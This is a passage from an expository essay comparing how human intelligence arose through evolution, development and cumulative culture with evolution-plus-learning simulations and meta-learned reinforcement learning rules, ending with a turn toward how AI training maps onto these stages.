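$$M\propto N^{1.55}\ \text{(rodents)},\qquad M\propto N^{1.056}\ \text{(primates)}.$$

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times heavier, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times heavier, because neurons get bigger in larger rodent brains but stay about the same size in primates. A capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain, while a capybara has 1.6 billion in 75 grams. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 35 kg.

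Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, because its average count of 86 billion neurons is close to the 93 billion that the primate rule predicts for a 1.5 kg brain. According to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, so humans have roughly three times as many. The human cortex fits the rule less well, with 16 billion neurons instead of the predicted 25 billion, but it still has twice as many as the cortex of a gorilla or an orangutan.

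Elephants and whales were possible counterexamples to this account. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion were in the cortex. Whales seemed to be a stronger counterexample, because earlier estimates from microscope slides were nearly 13 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) estimates only 3.2 billion for a minke whale's whole cortex, after the team divided half of it into 148 blocks and processed them all. They studied only one whale and did not test the pilot whale estimate.

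The human figure is well known but also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it comes from four men's brains. The only other study he found that used the same method examined five women's brains and averaged 67 billion neurons. He thinks the two datasets can only place the average somewhere between 61 and 99 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but the primate rule would still predict about 80 billion neurons for their average weight. So the claim that humans have "exactly as many neurons as expected" is too strong, though even by the lowest estimates humans have nearly twice as many as a gorilla.

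Generality is harder to explain by neuron counts. Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, yet the gap in ability is much larger between humans and gorillas than between gorillas and baboons. She suggests that abilities might grow exponentially with the number of neurons, or jump at some threshold. Nobody has found such a threshold. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, so if there is one, they presumably crossed it too.

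Total counts can also hide changes in layout. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* (2026) cites measurements in which left areas 44 and 45, which are important for language, are six to seven times larger in humans than in chimpanzees. This is about double the size they would have if they had only tripled along with the whole brain. However, the 2026 overview *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* describes an analysis of 201 species in which big evolutionary shifts in neuron numbers were rare and very old. Most of what makes primate brains efficient was in place long before there were humans.

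### Genes that enlarge the cortex and slow it down

To get more neurons, a fetus needs more of the cells that divide to produce them. Several genes found only in humans, all partial copies of older genes, increase the number of these cells. Adding one of these genes, *ARHGAP11B*, to chimpanzee brain organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, a kind of dividing cell that is important for expanding the neocortex. Blocking it in human organoids reduced the number to the chimpanzee level, according to *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*.

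The gene also affects brain development in whole animals. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* that the gene made ferrets produce neurons for longer. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* describes marmoset fetuses that carried the gene and grew a larger, folded neocortex, although a marmoset's neocortex is normally smooth at that age. The researchers examined the marmosets as fetuses, so nobody knows whether the gene would have made them more intelligent.

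The *NOTCH2NL* genes make progenitor cells copy themselves for longer before they turn into neurons. Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, estimate that versions able to make a protein appeared 2.2 to 3.7 million years ago. Other apes also have extra copies, but theirs probably don't produce a stable protein. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that progenitors without these genes matured too early and produced fewer neurons. It also reports that people who lack the genes can have unusually small heads, and people with extra copies can have large ones. The human cases are less clear evidence than the experiments because the affected stretch of chromosome also contains other genes.

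*Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* argues that selection later reduced the amount of protein these genes make, so more *NOTCH2NL* isn't simply better. The paper also described the copy numbers of two versions, A and B, as highly stable in living people. But with better sequencing, Real and colleagues found version A in every genome they examined and version B in only 46 of 69, often because a copy of A had overwritten it. Version B is therefore unlikely to be essential to a human mind.

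A third gene, *SRGAP2C*, affects synapses more than cell numbers. *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development* (Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the older gene, *SRGAP2A*, limits how many synapses a neuron receives and makes them mature faster. *SRGAP2C* blocks it, so neurons get more synapses, which take longer to mature. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (2025) puts the period of synapse formation at 5 to 10 years in humans, compared with months in macaques and weeks in mice.

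In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023) put the human gene *SRGAP2C* into macaques. They scanned the brains of four altered monkeys and four normal ones ten times between the ages of 3 and 36 months. The normal monkeys' brains reached full volume by 36 months, while the altered monkeys' brains started smaller and were still growing. The altered monkeys also did better on tests of planning and carrying out movements. The experiment is good evidence that one gene can delay a primate's brain development, but four animals are too few to show much about intelligence. The altered monkeys also weighed less in infancy, which might account for part of the early difference in brain size.

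These genes fit the claim that selection mainly supplied a learner. They change how many neurons and synapses there are and how long they take to mature, and none is known to specify anything about the world. A brain that matures slowly might also stay adjustable for longer, extending the critical periods in which experience has its largest effects. But slow development also means that parents have to feed a child for many years, and the child's brain needs a lot of energy. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that in early childhood the brain uses about two-thirds of the energy the body consumes at rest, while the body grows slowly. It is hard to see why selection would have favored this unless there was a great deal worth learning.

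### Dopamine and the motive to share

Humans might also differ in the signals that direct learning. In 2017 André Sousa and colleagues compared gene activity in 16 brain regions of humans, chimpanzees and macaques. The striatum, where dopamine helps adjust which actions an animal repeats, had the most genes whose activity differed specifically in humans. Some of these genes encode enzymes needed to produce dopamine. Humans also had more of a rare type of striatal neuron that contains one of these enzymes, tyrosine hydroxylase (TH).

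A 2026 study of brain scans, *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees*, found that the parts of the striatum that expanded in humans are highly heritable and are associated with people's scores on language and reasoning. It proposes that the larger striatum and the changes in dopamine evolved together. But the traits that explain differences among people may not explain how people differ from chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel makes the same point about brain size, which predicts ability much better between primate species than within a family.

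The cell types are less distinctive than they first seemed. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* (2026) found TH neurons mainly in mice, with some in bats. Bats also had a related type that researchers had considered specific to primates. If mice have plenty of TH neurons, having them can't be what makes a learner general, although their number and connections might still matter. Researchers also can't tell from gene activity whether a change affected how fast people learn or what they find rewarding.

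The behavioural evidence for a change in motivation is better. In 2006 Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello had an adult play cooperative games with toddlers and young chimpanzees, then stop partway through. The toddlers tried to get the adult to start again, even in games with no reward except playing, but the chimpanzees never did. Infants also point at things to share their interest in them, whereas captive apes that learn to point mostly do it to get something. A child who enjoys sharing attention will receive many more lessons than one who doesn't. This motivation could come from a change in the steering subsystem, but researchers haven't traced it to a circuit there.

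### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans were better at everything, even young children should outperform other apes on many kinds of problem. Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested this in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a reward as the cups hiding it changed places, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze or pointing, and working out what a person was trying to do.

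On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% and the orangutans 59%. The chimpanzees were much better than the children at using the stick. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74% and both kinds of ape around 35%. Herrmann and colleagues inferred that young humans have a specific advantage in learning from others, and that what they learn this way later gives them their wider superiority.

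Critics pointed out that the comparison favoured the children, who sat with a parent and watched a member of their own species, while the apes watched a human. Upbringing also matters, as Jamie Russell and colleagues reported in 2011 that apes raised in close communication with people did better on some of the social tasks than other captive apes. The children had also spent two and a half years in a human culture, so their lead on the social tasks could be partly a result of culture and not just the cause of it.

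The equal scores on physical tasks are also weaker evidence than they look. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to baboons and long-tailed macaques in 2012, and the monkeys did about as well as the great apes on most of it. A test that barely separates a macaque from a chimpanzee, which has several times as many neurons, may not detect what extra neurons add. The children were also only two, with brains far from fully developed, whereas many of the apes were much older. The comparison between children and apes shows that children who are no better than a chimpanzee at handling objects can already be much better at learning from people, but it doesn't show that adult humans owe their reasoning to culture alone.

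### Knowledge that nobody worked out alone

Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. People learn a technique from others accurately enough that it doesn't slip back, someone improves it, and the next learners start from the improved version. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts this process at the centre of *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846. The men had large brains and well-stocked ships, but all of them died in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The Inuit could live there because they had inherited snow houses, seal-hunting methods and clothing that no individual could have invented in a few winters, not because they were better at working out how to survive in the Arctic from scratch.

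Some inherited knowledge works without anyone understanding it. Bitter cassava contains compounds that release cyanide, and people in the Amazon remove them by scraping, grating, washing and waiting for days. The poisoning builds up slowly, so a clever person who skipped a step that seemed useless might not notice any harm for years. Henrich argues that in such cases people do better to copy faithfully than to reason for themselves. Children seem inclined to copy this way. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, chimpanzees dropped the pointless steps in opening a box when its walls were transparent, but children still copied them.

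In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tried to observe a ratchet by giving groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchins a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. After two and a half hours, at least two children had reached it in five of the eight groups of three- and four-year-olds. The children who got furthest received the most instruction, copied the most and were given the most stickers by other children.

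Recent work makes the boundary less sharp, because other animals can also learn skills from each other that they apparently couldn't invent. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of sanctuary chimpanzees a device that none of them solved in three months. After the team trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the technique. The same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues found that bumblebees could learn a two-step task from trained bees, even though no untrained bee worked it out alone. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman have argued that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, in that people can keep combining and extending what they have learned without reaching an obvious limit.

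### Why human capability rose so quickly

Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took to produce humans. This fact often appears in arguments about AI. Some people infer from it that AI might make a similar leap, a "sharp left turn", once training produces something that learns much faster than the training process does. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope uses cumulative culture to explain the human leap and argues that its cause was peculiar to evolution.

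In most species, nearly everything a generation learns dies with it, and only the slight change in the genome remains. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, so over a 20-year generation it makes

$$2\times 60\times 60\times 24\times 365\times 20\approx 1.3\times10^{9}\ \text{updates},$$

while selection makes one. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than the genome does. On this account, human brains didn't suddenly become far better learners. They had always learned quickly, and what changed was that the results stopped disappearing. Pope attributes the breadth of human ability to the same process, because each generation gave the next a wider range of things to learn from.

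The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, because it equates one change in a brain with one round of selection across a whole population, and nobody knows how to convert between them. The direction is surely right, though. Only about 500 generations have passed since farming began, too few for selection to have rebuilt the brain, and anatomically modern humans had already existed for well over 100,000 years by then. Something other than genes must explain most of the change since farming began.

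Pope's account doesn't explain why this happened to humans and not to chimpanzees, which also have fast-learning brains and learn from each other. The best reply is that brains first had to become able to use culture. Studies of apes raised by people come closest to testing this directly. In the early 1990s Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave 660 spoken requests to Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up around language, and to a two-year-old girl. Kanzi responded correctly to 72% and the girl to 66%. But two-year-olds go on to hold conversations, read and learn arithmetic, which Kanzi never did despite having access to much the same culture.

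The archaeological record suggests the same. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, the tools were mostly simple enough that people might plausibly have reinvented them without generations of accumulated knowledge. By then, brains had been getting larger for well over a million years, and the human-specific genes were already old.

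The two explanations are compatible, because a small improvement in learners can make a huge difference to what accumulates. Suppose that $K_g$ is the knowledge available to generation $g$, that a fraction $\rho$ of it survives transmission, and that people discover a fixed amount $m$ from scratch plus an amount $bK_g$ by building on what they already know. Then

$$K_{g+1}=(\rho+b)K_g+m.$$

If $\rho+b$ is below 1, knowledge levels off at $m/(1-\rho-b)$. With $b=0.02$ and $\rho=0.97$, that limit is $100m$. If $\rho$ rises to 0.99, knowledge never levels off, and after 500 generations, starting from nothing, it passes $14{,}000m$. Learners who are 2% better at passing on knowledge would therefore seem like a different kind of creature to an outside observer. In real cultures, population size, contact between groups and luck could also raise or lower $\rho$ without any change in the brain. Such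 changes might explain why modern humans existed for so long before their technology took off.

So Pope is probably right about why the rise was so fast, and his critics are right that it needed a biological change. He can accept their point, since he thinks that ancestral brains improved smoothly and that the improvement mattered little until culture could build on it. But his conclusion that evolution offers no lessons for AI doesn't quite follow, because other learners could also cross a threshold in their ability to retain and extend knowledge. Pope himself names two kinds of feedback that could speed up AI progress: AI systems that improve AI research, and systems that seek out their own training data. He expects either to cause a smaller jump than culture did, because AI developers don't discard anything like a billion updates for each one they keep.

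### Whether to count three stages

Culture meets the main requirement for a separate stage, since it retains information that neither the genome nor any one brain could hold. It also involves its own search. People often copy whoever is successful, so useful practices such as washing cassava can spread without anyone knowing why they work. In the earlier formula, only the design $\phi$ outlasted an individual, but for humans the formula also needs $K$.

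But culture has no learning machinery apart from the people in it. Every improvement in $K$ happened in someone's head, or in what several people did together, and each child has to learn it with an ordinary brain. Culture also wasn't added after evolution had finished the other two layers. Herculano-Houzel has argued that apes can't eat enough raw food in a day to support as many neurons as humans have, and that cooking may have removed this limit. If so, a cultural practice helped make the larger brain possible, and the larger brain could then support more culture.

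Deaf children in Nicaragua show the two working together. When schools for them opened in the late 1970s, the pupils had no shared language, only the gestures they used at home. They began to build a sign language, and younger children who learned it from them made its grammar richer. The children created structure that no adult had taught them, but developing it took more than one group of learners.

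"Three-stage" is therefore the better description of how humans acquired their knowledge and abilities, although "two-stage" is still adequate for how a single brain becomes able to learn. Much of the confusion about human generality comes from treating these as the same question. A person alone on an island from birth would have the same genome and a full lifetime of learning, but would presumably never invent arithmetic.

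The distinction matters for a machine trained on text, because its data are largely the written part of $K$. The machine doesn't have to repeat the thousands of generations of discovery behind that record, and its designers don't have to reproduce whatever made early humans good at making discoveries without one. They do need a learner that can absorb the record, which Kanzi could not do. A high exam score reflects both what the machine learned from the record and how well it reasons. The same is true for a student, but the machine has been trained on far more text than any student has read.

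Written culture also leaves things out. It records many more finished proofs than abandoned ones, and people teach much practical skill through demonstration and correction. Most importantly, human culture kept growing because learners added to it and other people tested their additions, then kept or rejected them. A machine could know everything in $K$ and still add nothing to it. Whether it can extend that knowledge and retain what it finds depends on the learner, however much text it inherits.

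## Simulations that combine evolution with learning

Researchers can't rerun the evolution of the human brain, but they can simulate small versions of both loops and change one part at a time. In these experiments, the outer loop has searched for starting connections, reward functions and even the network's learning rule.

### How learning can guide evolution

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes the best-known simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them improves its chances of reproducing. There are $2^{20}$ (about a million) arrangements, and a nearly correct one brings no benefit. If genes fixed every connection at random, a population of 1,000 would contain an organism with the correct arrangement about once in 1,000 generations.

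Hinton and Nowlan left some of the connections to learning. Each gene has three possible forms: 1 sets its connection correctly, 0 sets it wrongly, and ? leaves it undecided. At the start, a quarter of genes are 1s, a quarter are 0s and half are ?s. During its life an organism sets all its undecided connections at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits the target. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives its fitness as

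$$F=1+19\,\frac{1000-i}{1000},$$

where $i$ is the trial on which it succeeds, or 1,000 if it never does. An organism that is born correct therefore gets 20, and one that fails gets 1.

A single 0 makes success impossible. The chance of having none is

$$(3/4)^{20}\approx 0.003,$$

so about three of the first 1,000 organisms could find the target. On average 13 of their genes are undecided, which gives a typical one about a 1 in 9 chance of succeeding within 1,000 guesses. The first generation may well contain no successes, but mating keeps producing new combinations, and in Harvey's version successful organisms usually appeared between generations 5 and 15. They then had up to 20 times as many offspring as the rest.

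Harvey also calculated the expected fitness of organisms that have no wrong genes:

| Undecided genes | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 13 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20.00 |

An organism with 10 undecided genes does much better than one with 13 because it usually finds the target sooner. Selection therefore favours organisms with less left to learn, and 1s replace ?s over the generations. Descendants increasingly inherit what their ancestors had to discover by guessing, although learning never changes an organism's genes. This is the *Baldwin effect*, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the 0s have disappeared by about generation 20.

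Learning reduces the number of organisms needed, but not the number of guesses. A thousand organisms making up to 1,000 guesses each can make a million guesses in a single generation, almost as many as there are arrangements. Needing fewer organisms is a real saving for animals, since trying something out takes much less time and energy than growing a new animal. The saving is smaller on a computer, because checking an arrangement takes about the same amount of computation whether it comes from a guess or a new organism.

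#### Why some settings stay learned

The replacement of ?s by 1s slows and may never finish. Hinton and Nowlan explained this by weak selection, since an organism with only a few undecided genes learns the correct settings for them almost at once. In the table, going from one undecided gene to none raises fitness by 0.2%.

Harvey showed that chance matters too. Within about ten generations, half or more of the gene pool typically came from the first successful organism, including any ?s it carried. In a population of only 1,000, random variation in who breeds could then spread some of those ?s to everyone, leaving no 1 for selection to favour. After 500 generations, between 6% and 20% of genes were still undecided across his 20 runs, and in 19 of them at least one gene was a ? in every organism. Hinton and Nowlan's graph levels off at about 45%, which Harvey couldn't explain.

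If brains are similar in this respect, a skill that every infant learns quickly might never become innate, even if the genome had room to encode it. The fact that people learn a skill would then not show that it couldn't be inherited.

#### How artificial the task is

Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that would be extremely hard for evolution alone. They reported that a search without learning never solved it, and argued that even if an organism had the solution by luck, its offspring would lose it through mating. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this argument is wrong. An organism with the solution gets 20 times as many matings as the others, and about 1 in 19 of its offspring with random partners inherits the whole solution. It therefore leaves slightly more than one offspring with the solution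 on average, so the solution can spread.

In a simulation by Santos and colleagues, 14 of 100 populations without learning adopted the target within 150 generations. This is about how often 150,000 random guesses would hit a one-in-a-million target, so these populations still had to find it by luck. Learning makes success much more reliable, but it isn't necessary. Santos and colleagues say there was no clear evidence of Baldwin effects in nature, although cognitive scientists had used the idea to explain the origins of mind and language.

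Other features of the simulation favour the effect. The target never changes, so an answer learned in one generation is still useful to inherit in the next. Organisms can recognise the target when they reach it, an ability that Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge must evolve first. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* objects that random guessing is not really learning, though Hinton and Nowlan think a better learning method would strengthen the effect.

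In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, each connection also has its own gene, so there is always a mutation that makes the same change as learning. Real genomes instead encode processes of growth, as Erden stresses in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025). Hinton and Nowlan say their argument would still hold if each gene influenced many connections, but a learned skill can become innate only if some change in development happens to produce it.

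In this toy problem, cooperation can also make a partial solution worth having. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by putting organisms into groups of four, which succeeded if, for each gene, at least one member had the correct form. The average number of correct genes rose quickly to 16 out of 20 and then more slowly. Groups of such organisms already succeeded 97% of the time, so cooperation, like learning, reduced the need for each organism to be born with every correct gene.

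### Searching for a reward function

Hinton and Nowlan simply gave their organisms the ability to recognise success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function evolution ought to give a learner. They kept the learning algorithm fixed and let $\phi$ in the bilevel formula be the reward function. In their experiments, the best reward function differed from fitness itself.

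In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ between environments. The agent gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions. Agents that were rewarded only for not being hungry did very poorly. The best function gave these rewards:

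| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spends most of its time hungry, so the important difference is in the top row, a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward included some penalty for thirst while hungry, but the penalty had to be about the right size. When it was too large, agents drank so often that they didn't eat enough.

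The agent needs the penalty only because its life is short. With unlimited time, its learning algorithm would find the best behaviour for whatever reward it receives, so a reward for eating would be enough to teach it to drink. But to learn this way, the agent has to connect a drink with a meal that comes many steps later on the other side of the grid. The penalty for thirst teaches it to drink much sooner. The best reward therefore depends on the learner and its lifespan as well as on fitness, and a faster learner might need a different one.

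The second experiment produced something like play. Food was kept in two boxes, and it escaped if the agent didn't eat it immediately after opening a box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.01 when a box was half open, instead of −0.05. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at that point.

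In both experiments, the reward function captured what was the same in every environment, such as the usefulness of water, while the value function captured what differed, such as where the water was. The second claim of the two-stage account requires this division, which also shows how evolution could favour curiosity even when it brings no immediate benefit.

Singh and colleagues chose the few facts that a reward could depend on. A search for human social rewards would have no ready-made signal for "my companions respect me". They also tested every candidate reward, which is nothing like natural selection. The experiments show why an indirect reward can be better, but not how evolution would find one among an enormous number of possibilities.

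### Three nested loops

In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Thomas Miconi tried to evolve a network that could learn unfamiliar tasks by itself. He used three loops:

1. Within a trial lasting one simulated second, the network sees two signals in succession, each either 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1. It must remember the first signal in its ongoing activity.

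2. Over a lifetime of 400 trials of the same task, the network adjusts its connections after each answer, using only a signal of how wrong it was.

3. Over 1,000 generations, evolution changes the network's initial connections and how adjustable each one is.

At any moment, the strengths of the connections are

$$W+\Pi\odot P,$$

where $W$ is the inherited strengths, $\Pi$ is the inherited adjustability of each connection, $P$ is what the network has learned, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. $P$ starts at zero. The learning rule disturbs neurons at random, and after each answer it alters the connections so that disturbances that came before a large error become less likely to recur.

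Sixteen rules can turn two such signals into an answer. Miconi withheld the hardest, answering yes if the signals are the same, and its opposite, answering yes if they differ. That left 14 tasks for evolution. Each generation consisted of 500 mutated copies of one network, each given a random task and scored on its last 100 trials.

Before evolution, the network learned very little in a lifetime. By generation 1,000, it could learn the withheld same-or-different task from scratch within its 400 trials. In separate runs, Miconi withheld three other tasks, including one in which the network had to report the first signal and ignore the second, and networks learned these more easily.

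He then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without adjustable connections, evolved networks failed even on the tasks used during their evolution, and doubling the number of neurons didn't help. Adjustable connections among ten neurons were enough for some success, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more places to store information.

Miconi also replaced evolution with one very long lifetime, in which an unevolved network worked through 1,000 tasks in a row and kept what it had learned. It still performed at chance on the withheld task. This is only limited evidence that a single stage of learning isn't enough. Each generation of evolution combined the results of 500 lifetimes, so evolution drew on about half a million lifetimes of experience, while the long life covered only 1,000 tasks. The long-lived network also had to use one simple learning rule throughout,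 so the experiment shows that this rule needed help from evolution but leaves open whether other rules would.

The networks could learn a new task partly because they seem to have inherited most of what it required, and not only a general readiness to learn. In the evolved networks, Miconi could read from the neurons' activity whether the two signals matched, and lifetime learning mainly made this information more stable around the time of the answer. In a typical run, inherited strengths ranged from −1.60 to 1.77, while the learned values in $P$ stayed between −0.11 and 0.11.

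The networks could inherit so much because they had no genomic bottleneck. The genome stored two numbers for each of the 4,900 possible connections among 70 neurons. A network's life was also very simple. It lasted less than seven minutes of simulated time and contained only one task, so the network never had to learn a second without forgetting the first. Miconi says the tasks arguably involve "learning to memorize" more than learning to learn.

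### A slow learner that trains a fast one

An outer loop can also run within a single lifetime. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain contains two loops of its own. They started from the fact that people grasp the basics of a new video game in minutes, whereas the AI systems of the time needed the equivalent of thousands of hours. That speed is hard to explain if dopamine only adjusts connections a little after each surprise.

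One theory is that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, on many related tasks until it can learn a new task through changes in its activity, before its connections have changed much.

The model is a recurrent network that receives its previous action and the resulting reward along with its current observation. During training, reward prediction errors adjust the network's weights. The researchers then freeze the weights and give the network a new task. It still improves, because its activity carries a record of its past actions and their results. In-context learning in language models is similar. The network's fast learning needn't follow the same rule as the slow learning that produced it, and it can become specialised for the kind of task the network was trained on.

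One test came from experiments that Harry Harlow published in 1949. A monkey repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hides food. The first choice is a guess, but its outcome reveals which object will hide the food on every later trial with that pair. Monkeys needed several tries at first, but after enough pairs they chose correctly from the second trial onwards. The network learned to do the same, even with pictures it had never seen. NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* notes that the network's accuracy improved in a similar pattern to the monkeys', but that this doesn't show the brain uses the same method.

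Better evidence comes from *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, in which Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained mice on a task where the more rewarding choice kept changing. Blocking one kind of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes, stopped the mice from improving over many sessions. Expert mice could still adjust their choices from trial to trial when this change was blocked, but silencing the whole region impaired them. This is what we would expect if slow synaptic changes build a fast learner that then relies on neural activity, though the experiment covered only one simple task.

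Both loops in this theory fit inside one lifetime, so a learner could have two levels without two separate stages of training. But Miconi's networks without adjustable connections had the same two-level design and failed. He thinks his tasks needed a third level of learning. His networks were also very small, and each had to learn over 20,000 time steps, which he considered too many for gradient descent. So larger networks trained in other ways might not fail.

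### A learning rule discovered by machine

In Wang and colleagues' model, people wrote the rule that adjusted the weights. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used a computer to search for such a rule. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had searched for both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

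An ordinary reinforcement learning rule tells the agent to predict something definite, such as future reward. Oh and colleagues' agents choose actions and also produce extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network looks at what an agent did and what followed, then sets targets for the agent's choices and predictions. In simplified form,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_{\theta}D\big(\hat y_{\phi},y_{\theta_t}\big),\qquad \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[J(\theta_T,e)\big].$$

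Here $y_{\theta}$ is everything the agent outputs, $\hat y_{\phi}$ are the targets, and $D$ measures the distance between them. The inner loop moves the agent towards its targets. The outer loop changes $\phi$, the weights of the second network, so that the agents this network trains earn more reward, $J$. Since the targets determine what the agent learns from its experience, $\phi$ is in effect the learning rule.

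People still chose the structure of both networks, the games and the rewards, and they decided that agents would learn by gradient descent. They also kept some standard predictions, including how much reward each action would bring. The outer loop discovered one important part of a learning system, but it did so using gradient descent and a reinforcement learning method that people had designed.

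The researchers discovered their first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it averaged 13.86 on those games, higher than any rule designed by people had achieved. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, and the average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

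Since the search had used the same games, results on unfamiliar ones are more informative:

- On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat the published methods that Oh and colleagues compared it with.

- On Crafter, a survival game, it was competitive with existing methods.

- On NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, its score would have come third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams, without the game-specific knowledge that the top entries used.

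A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider set of 103 environments and performed better overall. That set included ProcGen, so Disco103's ProcGen score doesn't measure how well it handles new environments.

The discovered predictions were meaningful ones, of large rewards and of how uncertain the agent would soon be about what to do. The designers hadn't specified either, so a search can find useful things to predict by itself.

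Agents using these rules still start each new game knowing nothing about it, and have to practise for a long time. Only a way of learning carries over from earlier games. Compared with Miconi's networks, Disco57 is therefore a much cleaner artificial example of an outer loop that supplies a learner rather than knowledge. It doesn't show which kind of outer loop works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues complained in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that researchers had rarely compared the alternatives.

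### From small worlds to human intelligence

The simulations make parts of the two-stage account more plausible by showing that the mechanisms can work. A search that scores only the final outcome can produce useful rewards, starting connections and learning rules without anyone knowing in advance what they should be. But several very different kinds of search did this, including gradient descent and trying every option. This weakens the case that a good learner can only come from something like natural selection, and it makes a simulation's success weak evidence that human evolution worked the same way.

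None of the experiments tests whether an outer loop can produce general intelligence. Miconi's withheld tasks belonged to the same family of 16 as the ones evolution had used, and Disco57 was developed on some video games and tested on others. In human evolution, the new tasks were much less like the old ones. Our ancestors were selected for finding food, raising children and living with one another, and the resulting brain can learn to read and do algebra. A comparable experiment would evolve agents on foraging and social life, then test whether they could learn arithmetic from a teacher.

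Such agents would probably need several things that these experiments studied separately or left out: a genome too small to list their connections, a period of growth, rewards that evolved along with the learner, and other agents to learn from. Combining them could change the results. For example, a small genome would have prevented Miconi's networks from inheriting so much of each task, and they might then have evolved a more general way of learning, or failed. The computation needed for a brain-sized learner is a separate problem, but researchers could first try the combination with networks as small as Miconi's.

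## Which parts of AI training resemble evolution and childhood

In the simulations, researchers decided which process was the outer loop and which was the inner. Companies that train language models never had to decide this, so people who compare their methods with human intelligence have to choose which stage of training to call evolution and which to call a lifetime, and their choices differ widely.

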